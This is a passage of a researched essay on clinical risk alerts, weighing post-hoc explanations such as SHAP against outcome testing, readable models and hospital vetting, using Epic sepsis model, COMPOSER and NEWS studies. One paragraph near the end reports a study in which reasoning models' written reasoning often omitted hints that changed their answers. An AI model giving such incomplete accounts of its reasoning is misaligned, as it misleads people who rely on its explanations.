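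In a paper summarised in HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, Babic and colleagues say such lists give readers "ersatz understanding". The score still comes from the opaque calculation, and the explanation is constructed afterwards to fit it. A nurse who reads "heart rate 118: +13" may feel she understands the model when she has learned very little about it. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes similar problems with scans, where explanations can be unstable and match the model's workings poorly.

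Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, including Ghassemi, go further in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), tracing the field's troubles to two paradoxes, two conceptual confusions and five false assumptions. One of their arguments is that if an explanation reproduced everything the model computes, the model would be readable and would need no explanation. Any explanation of an opaque model must therefore differ from the model somewhere, and its reader can't know how much the difference matters. Instead of requiring explanations, they would have qualified experts test the system's predictions against real outcomes and certify its performance.

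An incomplete explanation can still be useful, so the dilemma proves less than it seems to. In the physiotherapy case, the nurse only needed to know that heart rate was the main reason for the alert, and a rough list would have been enough. She does have to trust that the list is right, so the explanation method needs proof of performance too. Developers could test it by changing the heart rate in many records and checking whether the scores change as the lists imply.

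Afroogh and colleagues write mainly about deep neural networks and large language models, and they exclude models that people can read directly. Many risk alerts come from simpler models, for which an exact list is sometimes possible. Afroogh and colleagues also accept that explanation tools help find faults during development.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) respond to critics of this kind. They grant that explanations are hard to evaluate, since there is usually no correct explanation to compare them with. In the 2022 preprint, they conclude that no criticism is decisive enough to justify abandoning research on better methods, especially in medicine, where closer oversight is desirable. That seems right as a case for continuing the research, but a hospital can accept it and still decline to put today's explanations on its screens.

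*To explain or not to explain?* describes a more practical position, that health professionals care more about using information from a source they trust than about knowing how it was produced. The clinicians in the simulated sepsis cases wanted both a trusted source and an explanation of how the information was produced.

### Two tests of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The first version was a logistic regression, like the Epic Deterioration Index, and Epic kept the details private.

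In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the Epic sepsis model, a test on patients from a place or period not used to build it. At the standard alert threshold, the model missed two in three admitted patients with sepsis (33% sensitivity), and about seven in eight alerts were false (12% positive predictive value), according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that several other health systems also got poor results.

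The second test, also at Michigan, found a different fault. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, asked whether the model identified patients before their doctors did. They used 77,582 hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. Their main measure was the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score *S* than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half:

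$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{sepsis}} > S_{\text{no sepsis}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_{\text{sepsis}} = S_{\text{no sepsis}})$$

Kamran and colleagues calculated the area under the ROC curve three times, each time leaving out more of the later predictions. This measure is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for a coin toss.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
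| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order suggesting that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The top row's impressive figures are worthless as a test of prediction because they include scores from when the patient already had sepsis. The middle row uses the usual method for judging such a model, and its results are similar to what the earlier Michigan researchers found. Its figures imply alerts in more than a fifth of all hospital stays.

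The bottom row excludes every prediction made after someone ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which checks for a sign of poor oxygen supply to the tissues. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered at least one of these before the patient met the criteria. Without those later predictions, the model did no better than chance. Its positive predictive value of 5% was about the same as the overall rate of sepsis, so an alert before any of these orders gave a physician almost no new information.

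This is a tough standard, because a physician who orders a lactate test may only half suspect sepsis, and an alert then could prompt her to give antibiotics sooner. When Kamran and colleagues removed only the predictions made after orders for antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC was 0.55, still poor. Early prediction is also difficult for any model because the record contains little data. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 orders on file when staff first acted, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis criteria.

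### Whether an explanation would have exposed the faults

An explanation with each alert would have done little to reveal the fault that the 2021 researchers found. Most false alerts would have listed plausible reasons, such as a fast heart rate and a fever, and missed patients would have had no alert to explain. Finding the fault required counting thousands of cases, and a nurse's own experience is too small a sample. If she saw ten alerts and one proved right, she couldn't tell whether the model's alerts were usually right 12% or 25% of the time.

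An explanation might have helped with the later finding. The first version used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a physician had already started treating him. A nurse who saw "antibiotic ordered" near the top of the list would have realised immediately that the score partly reflected the physician's decision to treat. Kamran and colleagues suspect that this input contributed to the system's poor performance before treatment.

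However, a general list of inputs would have given every hospital the same clue before it switched the model on. This was a documentation failure of the kind Lu and colleagues found in Epic's briefs. Even without a list, a nurse might have noticed the problem from alerts about patients who were already on an antibiotic drip.

Neither the nurse nor the hospital could have worked out from the clue how much harm the input did. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they counted only predictions made before staff acted. So removing antibiotics from the Epic model might not have fixed it. The clue was a good reason to run the test, but only the test could show that the early alerts were useless.

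The case is also a problem for supporters of proof. A hospital that saw only the AUROC of 0.87 would have had impressive evidence for a model that predicted what its physicians already knew. Performance figures can give false reassurance as easily as explanations can, and a busy purchasing committee is no more likely than a nurse to ask which predictions the figures include.

### Why a model needs more testing than a drug

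A drug comes with a list of conditions it treats, a dose, and trial evidence, and the pill is the same at every hospital. A hospital can therefore rely on a trial done elsewhere, although patients vary in how they respond.

Models perform less reliably when they move between hospitals. In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, built from many small decision trees. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, they found the threshold at each that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

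| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version did better at every site than the first, which had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14% on the same patients. But if Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own 14, it would have missed many more patients with sepsis. Drugs don't need doses that differ this much between states. Each health system had also tuned the model to its own past patients, so the versions they used differed slightly, and the results don't show how well the model works without tuning.

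Wong and colleagues suggest that the model probably does best with patients who arrive already infected and worst with complex patients who develop sepsis in the hospital. It also can't make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, the study excluded 30% of patients with sepsis because they met the criteria in that hour with no blood count available, so a sensitivity of 60% there applies only to the remaining patients with sepsis.

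Even at a single hospital, a model's measured performance depends on whether researchers count hospital stays or individual predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUROC of 0.86 and a positive predictive value of 14.5% for the model's second version when each hospital stay counts once. When each prediction counts separately, the AUROC is 0.62 and the positive predictive value is about 4%, or roughly 24 false alerts for every correct one. Staff whose system repeats its alerts will see results closer to the per-prediction figures. Wong and colleagues found that silencing repeats for eight hours cut the number of alerts considerably, though most of the remaining alerts were still false.

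Measuring how early an alert comes has a similar problem. Among patients whom the second version correctly identified, the median warning came 1.9 to 10.3 hours before they met the criteria known as Sepsis-3. But doctors don't wait for those criteria. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real cases and recommended antibiotics an average of 7 hours before the patient met them. Much of the apparent warning time may therefore give doctors no advance warning, although spotting sepsis in a written summary is probably easier than on a busy ward. Wong and colleagues also compared the model with what staff did, and it held up better than the original had. Its median lead over the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture was still 1.4 to 7.1 hours, and its AUROC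 dropped only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

Supporters of proof would answer most of this by having each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it and keep testing it afterwards. Like a drug, the model would have a stated purpose and known limits. Gabriel Wardi, who helped develop a rival sepsis model, told Physician's Weekly that most existing algorithms have no well-defined "condition for use". Local testing can also check for bias. Wong and colleagues compared the model's accuracy by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found that it did not perform disproportionately badly for any group after accounting for the group's rate of sepsis.

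This answer works for a large hospital with analysts. A small one with 2,000 admissions a year, 3% of them with sepsis, would have only 60 cases to test on. If the model caught 36 of those, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 72%. A care home might need decades to collect as many cases. Small providers would have to pool their records or rely on tests done at similar places, but the differences between sites make it doubtful that those results would hold locally.

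Monitoring becomes harder once a model is in use, because the alerts change what staff do. Besides counting some successes as false alerts, monitoring may count some false alerts as correct. If an alert prompts a physician to order cultures and antibiotics, it may count as correct because Sepsis-3 uses those orders as evidence of infection. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, though sepsis rates stayed steady after the switch to the new version. They call it a widely recognised problem with no standard solution.

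Developers can also build some of the caution into the model. COMPOSER, the sepsis model that Wardi helped develop at UC San Diego, compares each patient with those in its training data and marks the case "indeterminate" if the patient is too different from them. Its developers report that this reduced false alarms by 75% to 85%. COMPOSER marked 20% of episodes without sepsis and 8% of those with it as indeterminate. This is a useful alternative to explanation because it is specific to each patient and removes some wrong alerts before a nurse has to judge them. However, some patients with sepsis get no prediction when they might need one.

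### Alerts linked to fewer deaths

An accurate alert can still be useless if staff ignore it or would have acted without it. The equivalent of a drug trial is a study of patient outcomes, and such studies are rare.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,217 patients with sepsis at two emergency departments in San Diego, 5,065 from before the hospitals introduced the model, COMPOSER, and 1,152 from the five months after. Nurses received the alerts and decided whether to call a physician. They each got fewer than two alerts a month on average, and answered over half of them with "Will Notify MD Immediately". The share of patients who received the full recommended set of sepsis treatments and tests rose to 53.4%, 5 percentage points higher than the researchers expected without COMPOSER.

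Deaths in hospital were 1.9 percentage points lower than expected, a relative fall of 17%, with a confidence interval of 0.3 to 3.5 points. The actual death rate fell by only 0.8 points, from 10.3% to 9.5%. The larger figure comes from a statistical model, which used earlier trends and the patients' characteristics to estimate that the rate would have risen to 11.4% without COMPOSER. That estimate may well be right, but the figure of 22 lives saved depends on it. The simple before-and-after difference amounts to about nine lives. Only one of the two hospitals had a statistically significant fall.

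The number of patients with sepsis also rose, from 7.2 a day to 7.9, so there were about 0.74 deaths a day among them before COMPOSER and 0.75 after. The later period ran from December to April, so winter infections may explain the rise. But if alerts led staff to order more cultures and antibiotics, more patients with mild illness would have met the definition of sepsis, and the death rate would have dropped without anyone being saved. The recorded severity of illness was about the same in both periods, which is some evidence against this second explanation.

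Patients got antibiotics sooner when nurses said they would notify a physician. That is consistent with the alerts saving lives, but nurses presumably notified physicians more readily about patients who looked ill. Boussina and colleagues, several of whom developed COMPOSER, say that a study without randomisation can't establish causation. They also didn't measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

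The result isn't evidence against explanations either. The study compared having COMPOSER with not having it, so it couldn't separate the effect of the score from the effect of anything else on the nurse's screen. If the alert listed contributing factors, they may have helped it work.

Explanations mattered less in the system that Nahass and colleagues evaluated, because it called the rapid response team automatically and no ward nurse had to decide whether to escalate the alert. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, reports that the automatic calls were associated with fewer inpatient deaths and more visits by the team. The extra visits alone could explain the lower mortality, since an experienced team that sees more patients may save more of them even if a fairly crude rule picks the patients. To credit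 the model, researchers would have to compare it with another way of choosing the same number of patients.

Randomised trials, which assign patients or wards by chance, address most of these doubts about cause. Boussina and colleagues mention two small ones. In a trial with 142 intensive care patients, a machine-learning alert for severe sepsis reduced deaths and shortened stays. The other trial tested Epic's sepsis score at a single centre. Patients whose caregivers used the score spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next 28 days. So a score that did badly at Michigan may have helped patients elsewhere, perhaps because staff there had a better plan for responding to it. Both trials compared an alert with no alert. To find out whether explanations matter, researchers would have to give caregivers the same alerts with and without explanations.

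## The case for models that can be read directly

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that decisions with serious effects on people's lives call for interpretable models, meaning models simple enough that a person can read and check the whole calculation. She objects to the opaque model itself, while people who want explanations or proof start with one and ask what should come with it.

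Rudin's main argument is that a complete explanation of an opaque model would itself be a readable model. She concludes that hospitals should use the readable model. Afroogh and colleagues later made the same argument but concluded that hospitals should rely on testing instead of explanations.

### A second model that can disagree with the first

Rudin describes an explanation added afterwards as a separate model that imitates the original. If the two match 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in the remaining 10% of cases. In the hospital with 135 alerts, that would mean 13 or 14 misleading explanations that look just like the others.

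A model that imitates another one well can also mislead people about how the original works. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model that used race and other inputs to imitate its scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks they had no grounds for this. Age and criminal history vary with race in the data, so a model that uses race can closely imitate one that doesn't.

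She also argues that people can more easily combine a score with what they know if the model is readable. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and Rudin suspects many don't know this. Similarly, a nurse who is worried about a patient's oxygen level should add that worry to the score only if the model hasn't already counted it, and she can't tell this from an opaque alert.

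Scores that use more inputs are also more likely to contain a mistake. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, and if staff mistype 1% of them, most defendants' scores will contain at least one error. At the same error rate, about 27% of scores built on 31 inputs would contain one, compared with 7% of scores built on seven.

### Adding up a score by hand

The second version of the National Early Warning Score uses seven measurements. Here is the score for the invented 78-year-old woman two days after her hip operation:

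| Measurement | Her value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 26 | 3 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | Yes | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 118 | 0 |
| Pulse | 104 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 37.6°C | 0 |
| **Total** | | **7** |

A total of 7 calls for an emergency response. If the nurse counts the breaths again and gets 20, the three points for breathing disappear and the total falls to 4, below the threshold of 5 for an urgent review. She can work this out at the bedside and get the same answer as the computer.

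She can also see where the score is crude. A patient taking 24 breaths a minute gets two points and one taking 25 gets three, but one taking 40 also gets three. The score ignores trends, so a patient whose breathing sped up overnight gets the same points as one who has breathed that fast for a week. A nurse who knows this can allow for it. She still can't tell from the score whether this patient will deteriorate, and most patients who trigger a NEWS alert don't deteriorate.

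Experts chose the points in NEWS, but a computer can build a readable model from data. Rudin describes methods that search for the model *f* with the lowest total of errors and complexity:

$$\min_f \left(\text{share of training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong} + \lambda \times \text{size of } f\right)$$

The size might be the number of rules, and λ is the penalty for each rule. With λ at 0.01, the computer adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search can take a lot of computation, but on data from Broward County, Florida, it produced a model that was about as accurate as COMPAS with only three rules, based on age, sex and past offences.

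### How SHAP divides a score

The usual alternative to a readable model is an opaque one whose estimates come with a list of SHAP values. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which takes the difference between a patient's estimated risk and the average estimate and divides it among the model's inputs. It uses a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings fairly among its players.

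Suppose a model uses only heart rate and lactate. Its average estimate is 5%, which is the baseline. If the model has only this patient's fast heart rate, the estimate is 15%. If it has only her raised lactate, the estimate is 25%, and with both it is 45%. (Most models can't run with an input missing, so SHAP averages the estimates over the values the missing input might have taken.)

SHAP has to divide the rise of 40 percentage points between the two inputs. The difficulty is that each input adds a different amount depending on which comes first:

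| Order | Heart rate adds | Lactate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, then lactate | 10 (from 5 to 15) | 30 (from 15 to 45) |
| Lactate, then heart rate | 20 (from 25 to 45) | 20 (from 5 to 25) |
| **Average** | **15** | **25** |

SHAP uses the averages, so the display would read "heart rate +15, lactate +25". The general formula for the share of input *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

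*F* is the full set of inputs, *S* is any set of inputs that could come before *i*, and *f*(*S*) is the estimate from the inputs in *S* alone. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, this fraction is always one half, so heart rate gets ½(15 − 5) + ½(45 − 25) = 15.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only this division meets three conditions: the shares add up to the total rise, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share doesn't shrink if the model changes so that the input contributes more. But a model with 31 inputs, like the Epic Deterioration Index, has more than two billion combinations of inputs, so software usually relies on sampling or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

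A real list looks much the same. *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* describes an intensive care patient with an estimated 84% risk of death. SHAP attributed 31 points of that to a high ratio of C-reactive protein (a sign of inflammation) to albumin (a blood protein).

### What the shares leave out

Suppose the nurse in the two-input example learns that the heart rate reading was faulty. She might subtract its 15 points from 45% and get a risk of 30%, but the model's estimate without the heart rate is 25%. Together, the two inputs raise the estimated risk by 10 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP splits those 10 points equally between them. If the alert threshold were 28%, her result would still justify the alert, but the model would no longer trigger one. This is the kind of disagreement between explanation and model that Rudin warns about, and it occurs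 here even though the listed contributions add up exactly to the model's original estimate.

The shares also depend on the baseline. If the developer compares the same patient with intensive care patients instead, the average estimate might be 20%, with 22% for her heart rate alone and 41% for her lactate alone. The combined estimate is still 45%, but heart rate now gets 3 points and lactate gets 22. Both lists are valid, because a fast heart rate is less unusual in intensive care, but a nurse who doesn't know the comparison group can easily misread either one.

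Overlapping inputs cause a similar problem. Suppose the model in the original example also uses the average heart rate over the past hour, which adds no new information about this patient. SHAP now gives each heart-rate entry about 7 points and lactate nearly 27. The patient and the estimate haven't changed, but heart rate looks much less important because its share is spread over two lines. Vital signs overlap a lot, and software often makes the problem worse by treating them as unrelated, in effect calculating risks for combinations of values that no patient would have.

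The shares, like any list of factors, can't show that the score is right or that an input is causing the illness. The 5% baseline and the two shares would still add up to 45% even if this patient's true risk were 4%.

SHAP is much less useful for a model that simply adds up weighted inputs. Lundberg and Lee show that if the inputs are unrelated, the share of the prediction SHAP assigns to each input is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. Anyone with the weights and averages could calculate that, so publishing them would be enough.

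### When two methods give different reasons

SHAP has several rivals, and they often give different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often met disagreements. Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on data about defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. They measured, among other things, how many of the top *k* inputs two explanations have in common:

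$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top } k \text{ of A} \,\cap\, \text{top } k \text{ of B}|}{k}$$

If one explanation method lists breathing rate, oxygen and age, and another lists breathing rate, pulse and temperature, their agreement is one third. The methods often differed on which inputs mattered most, their order, and even whether an input raised or lowered the score. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

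None of those data came from patients, and results from medical data vary. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, SHAP and LIME shared one to four of their top five inputs. The two methods agreed completely on the top three inputs in *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*. But in *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, the highest correlation between any two of three methods was only 0.11.

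SHAP and LIME can disagree and both be right, because they describe different things. SHAP measures how far an input moves the estimate from the average, while LIME fits a simple model to cases close to this patient. A nurse who sees only one list has no way to know this. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, since developers can aim for it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control how much the methods disagree when they train a model.

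The closest evidence on risk alerts comes from an Australian study, *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023). It examined models that predict, up to eight hours ahead, when a ward patient's vital signs will set off a hospital's existing alarm. The alarm system records which vital sign set it off, so the researchers could check, for correct predictions only, whether an explanation had ranked that vital sign first.

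For a model made of decision trees, SHAP's top factor matched the recorded trigger 48% of the time. For a neural network, the figure was 69% with SHAP and 73% with Deep Taylor Decomposition. Much of the difference came from alerts whose top factor was an administrative detail that can't set off the alarm, such as how long the patient had been in hospital. When Brankovic and colleagues left those out, all the figures rose to between 75% and 80%.

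They also report that explanations agreed on the top factor 84% of the time, on the top two 20%, and on the top three less than 3%. These figures mix differences between explanation methods with differences between models, so SHAP isn't necessarily the cause of the disagreement. The 84% is also hard to reconcile with their other results. An administrative detail was the top factor in 37% of the tree model's alerts but in under 3% of the neural network's with Deep Taylor Decomposition, so those two should have disagreed more than 16% of the time. The drop in agreement from one factor to three matters more in practice, because a typical display lists several.

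### Clinicians who weren't bothered

Several of the same researchers then asked clinicians about such disagreements. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. Each saw a prototype alert for each of two patients, with three contributing factors from one method and three from another. All the alerts were correct. For one patient, Method 1's top factor was the vital sign that later set off the alarm, which Method 2 didn't list. For the other patient, both methods listed it but ranked it differently.

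The disagreement didn't worry the clinicians much, as long as the alerts were accurate. Most saw an alert as a prompt to review the patient, and they could do that with either list. One senior doctor noted that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion. A senior nurse said she would take an accurate warning seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because finding the cause was the staff's job.

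This is sensible in intensive care, where a doctor or nurse can examine the patient within a minute. But it also complicates the case for explaining every alert, because these clinicians were content with explanations that couldn't all be right about the trigger. A home-care worker would have more reason to worry about a wrong explanation. If she gets a phone alert to check the client's temperature when the problem is breathing, she may not have the training to look further.

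The study didn't include conflicting explanations of a *false* alert, so it can't show how clinicians would respond to them. Disagreement in that case might be a useful warning, or staff might pick whichever list supported what they already thought. Some participants found odd factors unsettling. The doctor who was untroubled by the disagreement also said that information out of context could make them "less certain".

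### Explanations that sound right

Twelve of Rahman's 14 participants linked trust to how well the system fitted their own thinking. One senior doctor preferred Method 2 because it "fits with my ground truth". But Method 2 had missed the vital sign that set off the alarm for one of the two patients.

An explanation can fit the clinician's beliefs but not the model's calculation, or the calculation but not the patient's condition. If a model gives a high score mainly because the patient has been in hospital for three weeks, a SHAP list with "length of stay" at the top is accurate. It would still count as a miss in Brankovic and colleagues' test, and a nurse in Rahman's study said she learned little from length of stay that she didn't already know. A list with "oxygen level" at the top would satisfy clinicians but misdescribe the model.

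*Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* (Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper, examines models that predict which children will return to hospital within 30 days. Senior health administrators had named the predictors they thought mattered. The top five weights of a readable regression included only one of them, while the explanations of two opaque models each included at least three. The regression calculates its predictions directly from its weights, so their poor match with the administrators' list can't be a fault in the explanation. Agreement with expert opinion is therefore a poor test of whether an explanation is accurate.

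The number of recorded vital signs ranked high in several of the Australian deterioration models, and this unexpected factor may be the most useful one to show caregivers. Nurses measure more often when they are worried, so part of the score may reflect their own concern. The antibiotic input in Epic's first sepsis model had the same weakness. An explanation that left out the number of measurements to look more clinical would hide this problem.

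Explanations written by language models make this problem worse, because these models write fluently whether or not they are right. If a hospital uses one to turn a SHAP list into a plain sentence, the nurse reads a paraphrase of an approximation. The language model may also add a cause that isn't in the list, turning "albumin low: +6" into "she is at risk because she is malnourished". If it receives only the patient's record and the score, it has no access to the risk model's calculation, so its explanation is a guess about the patient.

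If a language model also made the prediction, its explanation still might not reflect how it reached that prediction. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. These weren't clinical questions, and newer models may do better, but the reasoning would have looked complete to anyone who didn't know about the hint. For a risk alert, a fixed sentence with blanks for the top factors is much easier to check, though duller to read.

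### The asthma rule

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a study of pneumonia patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers in the 1990s trained several kinds of model to help decide which of these patients could safely stay at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another model consisted of readable rules, one of which gave patients with asthma a *lower* risk of death. Doctors who read that rule recognised that it reflected the intensive care these patients received.

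The neural network had learned from the same records and had probably picked up the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected for asthma, but they couldn't tell what else the network had learned, so they chose a less accurate logistic regression.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the pneumonia data with a newer kind of readable model. It uses a graph for each input to show how the risk changes with that input's value, plus a few graphs for pairs of inputs, and adds up the results. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with similar ones for heart disease and a history of chest pain. An expert could correct each graph by hand, and the model was about as accurate as the opaque models they compared it with.

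A SHAP analysis of many patients might also have revealed the asthma pattern. Rudin herself says that an explanation would have exposed the x-ray model that had learned to recognise the hospital's equipment. But a readable model lets someone check every pattern in it before the hospital switches it on. That person must know enough medicine to notice when a pattern is strange. A false pattern that sounds plausible could get past every reader, so a readable model, like any other, needs testing on patients.

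### How much accuracy a readable model loses

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data with meaningful inputs such as age or blood pressure. When she worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. Being able to read the results helped the team find mistakes in the data, and fixing those improved the predictions far more than switching algorithms did. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* takes the same view of health care.

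The evidence on deterioration is less favourable to her. In Edelson and colleagues' comparison of six scores, the opaque eCART had an AUROC of 0.895 and the second version of NEWS had 0.831. This is a large gap, but eCART also uses laboratory results, which NEWS does not. NEWS did slightly better than the more complicated Epic Deterioration Index, which had an AUROC of 0.808. In Wong and colleagues' study, Epic's tree-based sepsis model also outperformed its earlier regression model, but only the newer model was tuned locally.

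A fairer test gives every kind of model the same data. In *Multicenter Comparison of Machine Learning Methods and Conventional Regression for Predicting Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* (2016), Churpek and colleagues did this with nearly 270,000 ward patients at five hospitals. A plain logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.74, a regression that let the effect of each input follow a curve had 0.77, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, had 0.80. Curves help because risk rises when a heart rate is either very slow or very fast, which a straight line can't capture. A curve can also be drawn on paper, so the second regression closed half of the gap with the random forest without becoming less readable.

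More recently, Brown, Marostica and colleagues (2026) compared models on a related problem in *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction*. The models predicted which emergency department patients would be admitted to hospital, using 23 facts available on arrival. CatBoost, a tree-based model, had an AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.802 for logistic regression. Per 1,000 arrivals, of whom about 323 were admitted, CatBoost correctly identified roughly 20 more admissions and raised 38 fewer false alarms than logistic regression.

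Better tuning and coding would probably have narrowed the gap between the regression and CatBoost, though. Brown and colleagues barely tuned the regression, and they coded categories such as the patient's complaint as whole numbers, so it treated complaint 12 as twice complaint 6. CatBoost could handle the categories properly.

In heart surgery, the gap is very small. Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues (2026), in *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, describe a study of more than 220,000 adults in which machine-learning models predicted deaths in hospital with an AUROC of about 0.83, compared with 0.82 for EuroSCORE II, an established regression score. The newer models' estimates were no closer to the actual death rates. They also cite a broad review that found no consistent advantage for machine learning over logistic regression, though they expect machine learning to help more with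 data such as scans and continuous monitor readings.

Ward deterioration probably falls in between, since the record contains both simple facts and changes over time. Rudin's claim holds reasonably well for a surgeon's one-off risk estimate. On a ward, the best readable model would probably miss some patients that an opaque one would catch, though far fewer than a comparison with NEWS suggests.

### Whether hundreds of inputs are still readable

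Some of that accuracy comes from using more inputs, which makes a model harder to read. Rudin notes that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. NEWS is within that limit, with seven measurements. A regression with 200 inputs is still a sum of weighted values, but no nurse will read through it during a night shift.

Caruana and colleagues faced this problem with another of their models, which predicted readmission from nearly 4,000 inputs. They sorted the inputs by how much each contributed to a particular patient's risk, so that a doctor could read the top few. On a screen this would look just like a SHAP list, but it would be more accurate because each entry is an actual step in the calculation. Still, nobody is likely to study thousands of graphs closely, so another rule like the asthma one could easily go unnoticed.

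Individual weights can be misleading too. The Australian readmission regression used the number of previous hospital stays and its square as separate inputs, so neither weight can be interpreted alone. When a model includes both systolic and average blood pressure, one weight may have the opposite sign from what a doctor would expect, because the other compensates for it. *No silver bullet* points out that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition, and argues that even decision trees need explaining. Rudin accepts that the term's meaning varies by field and describes a range from fully readable models to lightly constrained ones.

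This vagueness only slightly weakens her practical proposals. The stricter one would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. In the version that *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats, anyone who deploys an opaque model must prove that no such alternative exists. This would be hard to prove, and Rudin admits that a broad ban could drive companies away. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports the opposing view that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average, opaque or not.

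Even on that view, someone has to check that the opaque model is better. Rudin's weaker proposal would require companies that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are. A hospital could then see that a readable model would miss, say, two more of its 50 deteriorating patients than the opaque one, and decide whether to accept that in exchange for a score its nurses could check.

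When secrecy is the only obstacle to reading a model, as with the Epic Deterioration Index, disclosure would make it readable without changing its accuracy. If Epic published the weights, hospitals could read the model they already use.

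## The case for having the institution vet the model

Supporters of institutional vetting argue that the hospital should check the model for its nurses. A nurse on a night shift has a few minutes for each alert and other patients waiting, so she wouldn't read the model's weights even if Epic published them. The hospital would test the model on its own patients, tell staff where it is weak, train them, track the model's errors and give staff someone to call when it seems wrong. A nurse could then treat an alert much as she treats a potassium result from the laboratory.

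*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) develops the comparison with laboratory tests. Clinicians understand a test's sensitivity and specificity but often have little idea how it works. They trust the result because specialists run the test and regulators make sure it is reliable. Sendak and colleagues add that doctors disagree about how to define sepsis and don't fully understand why it develops, so it isn't obvious what a full explanation of a sepsis score would contain.

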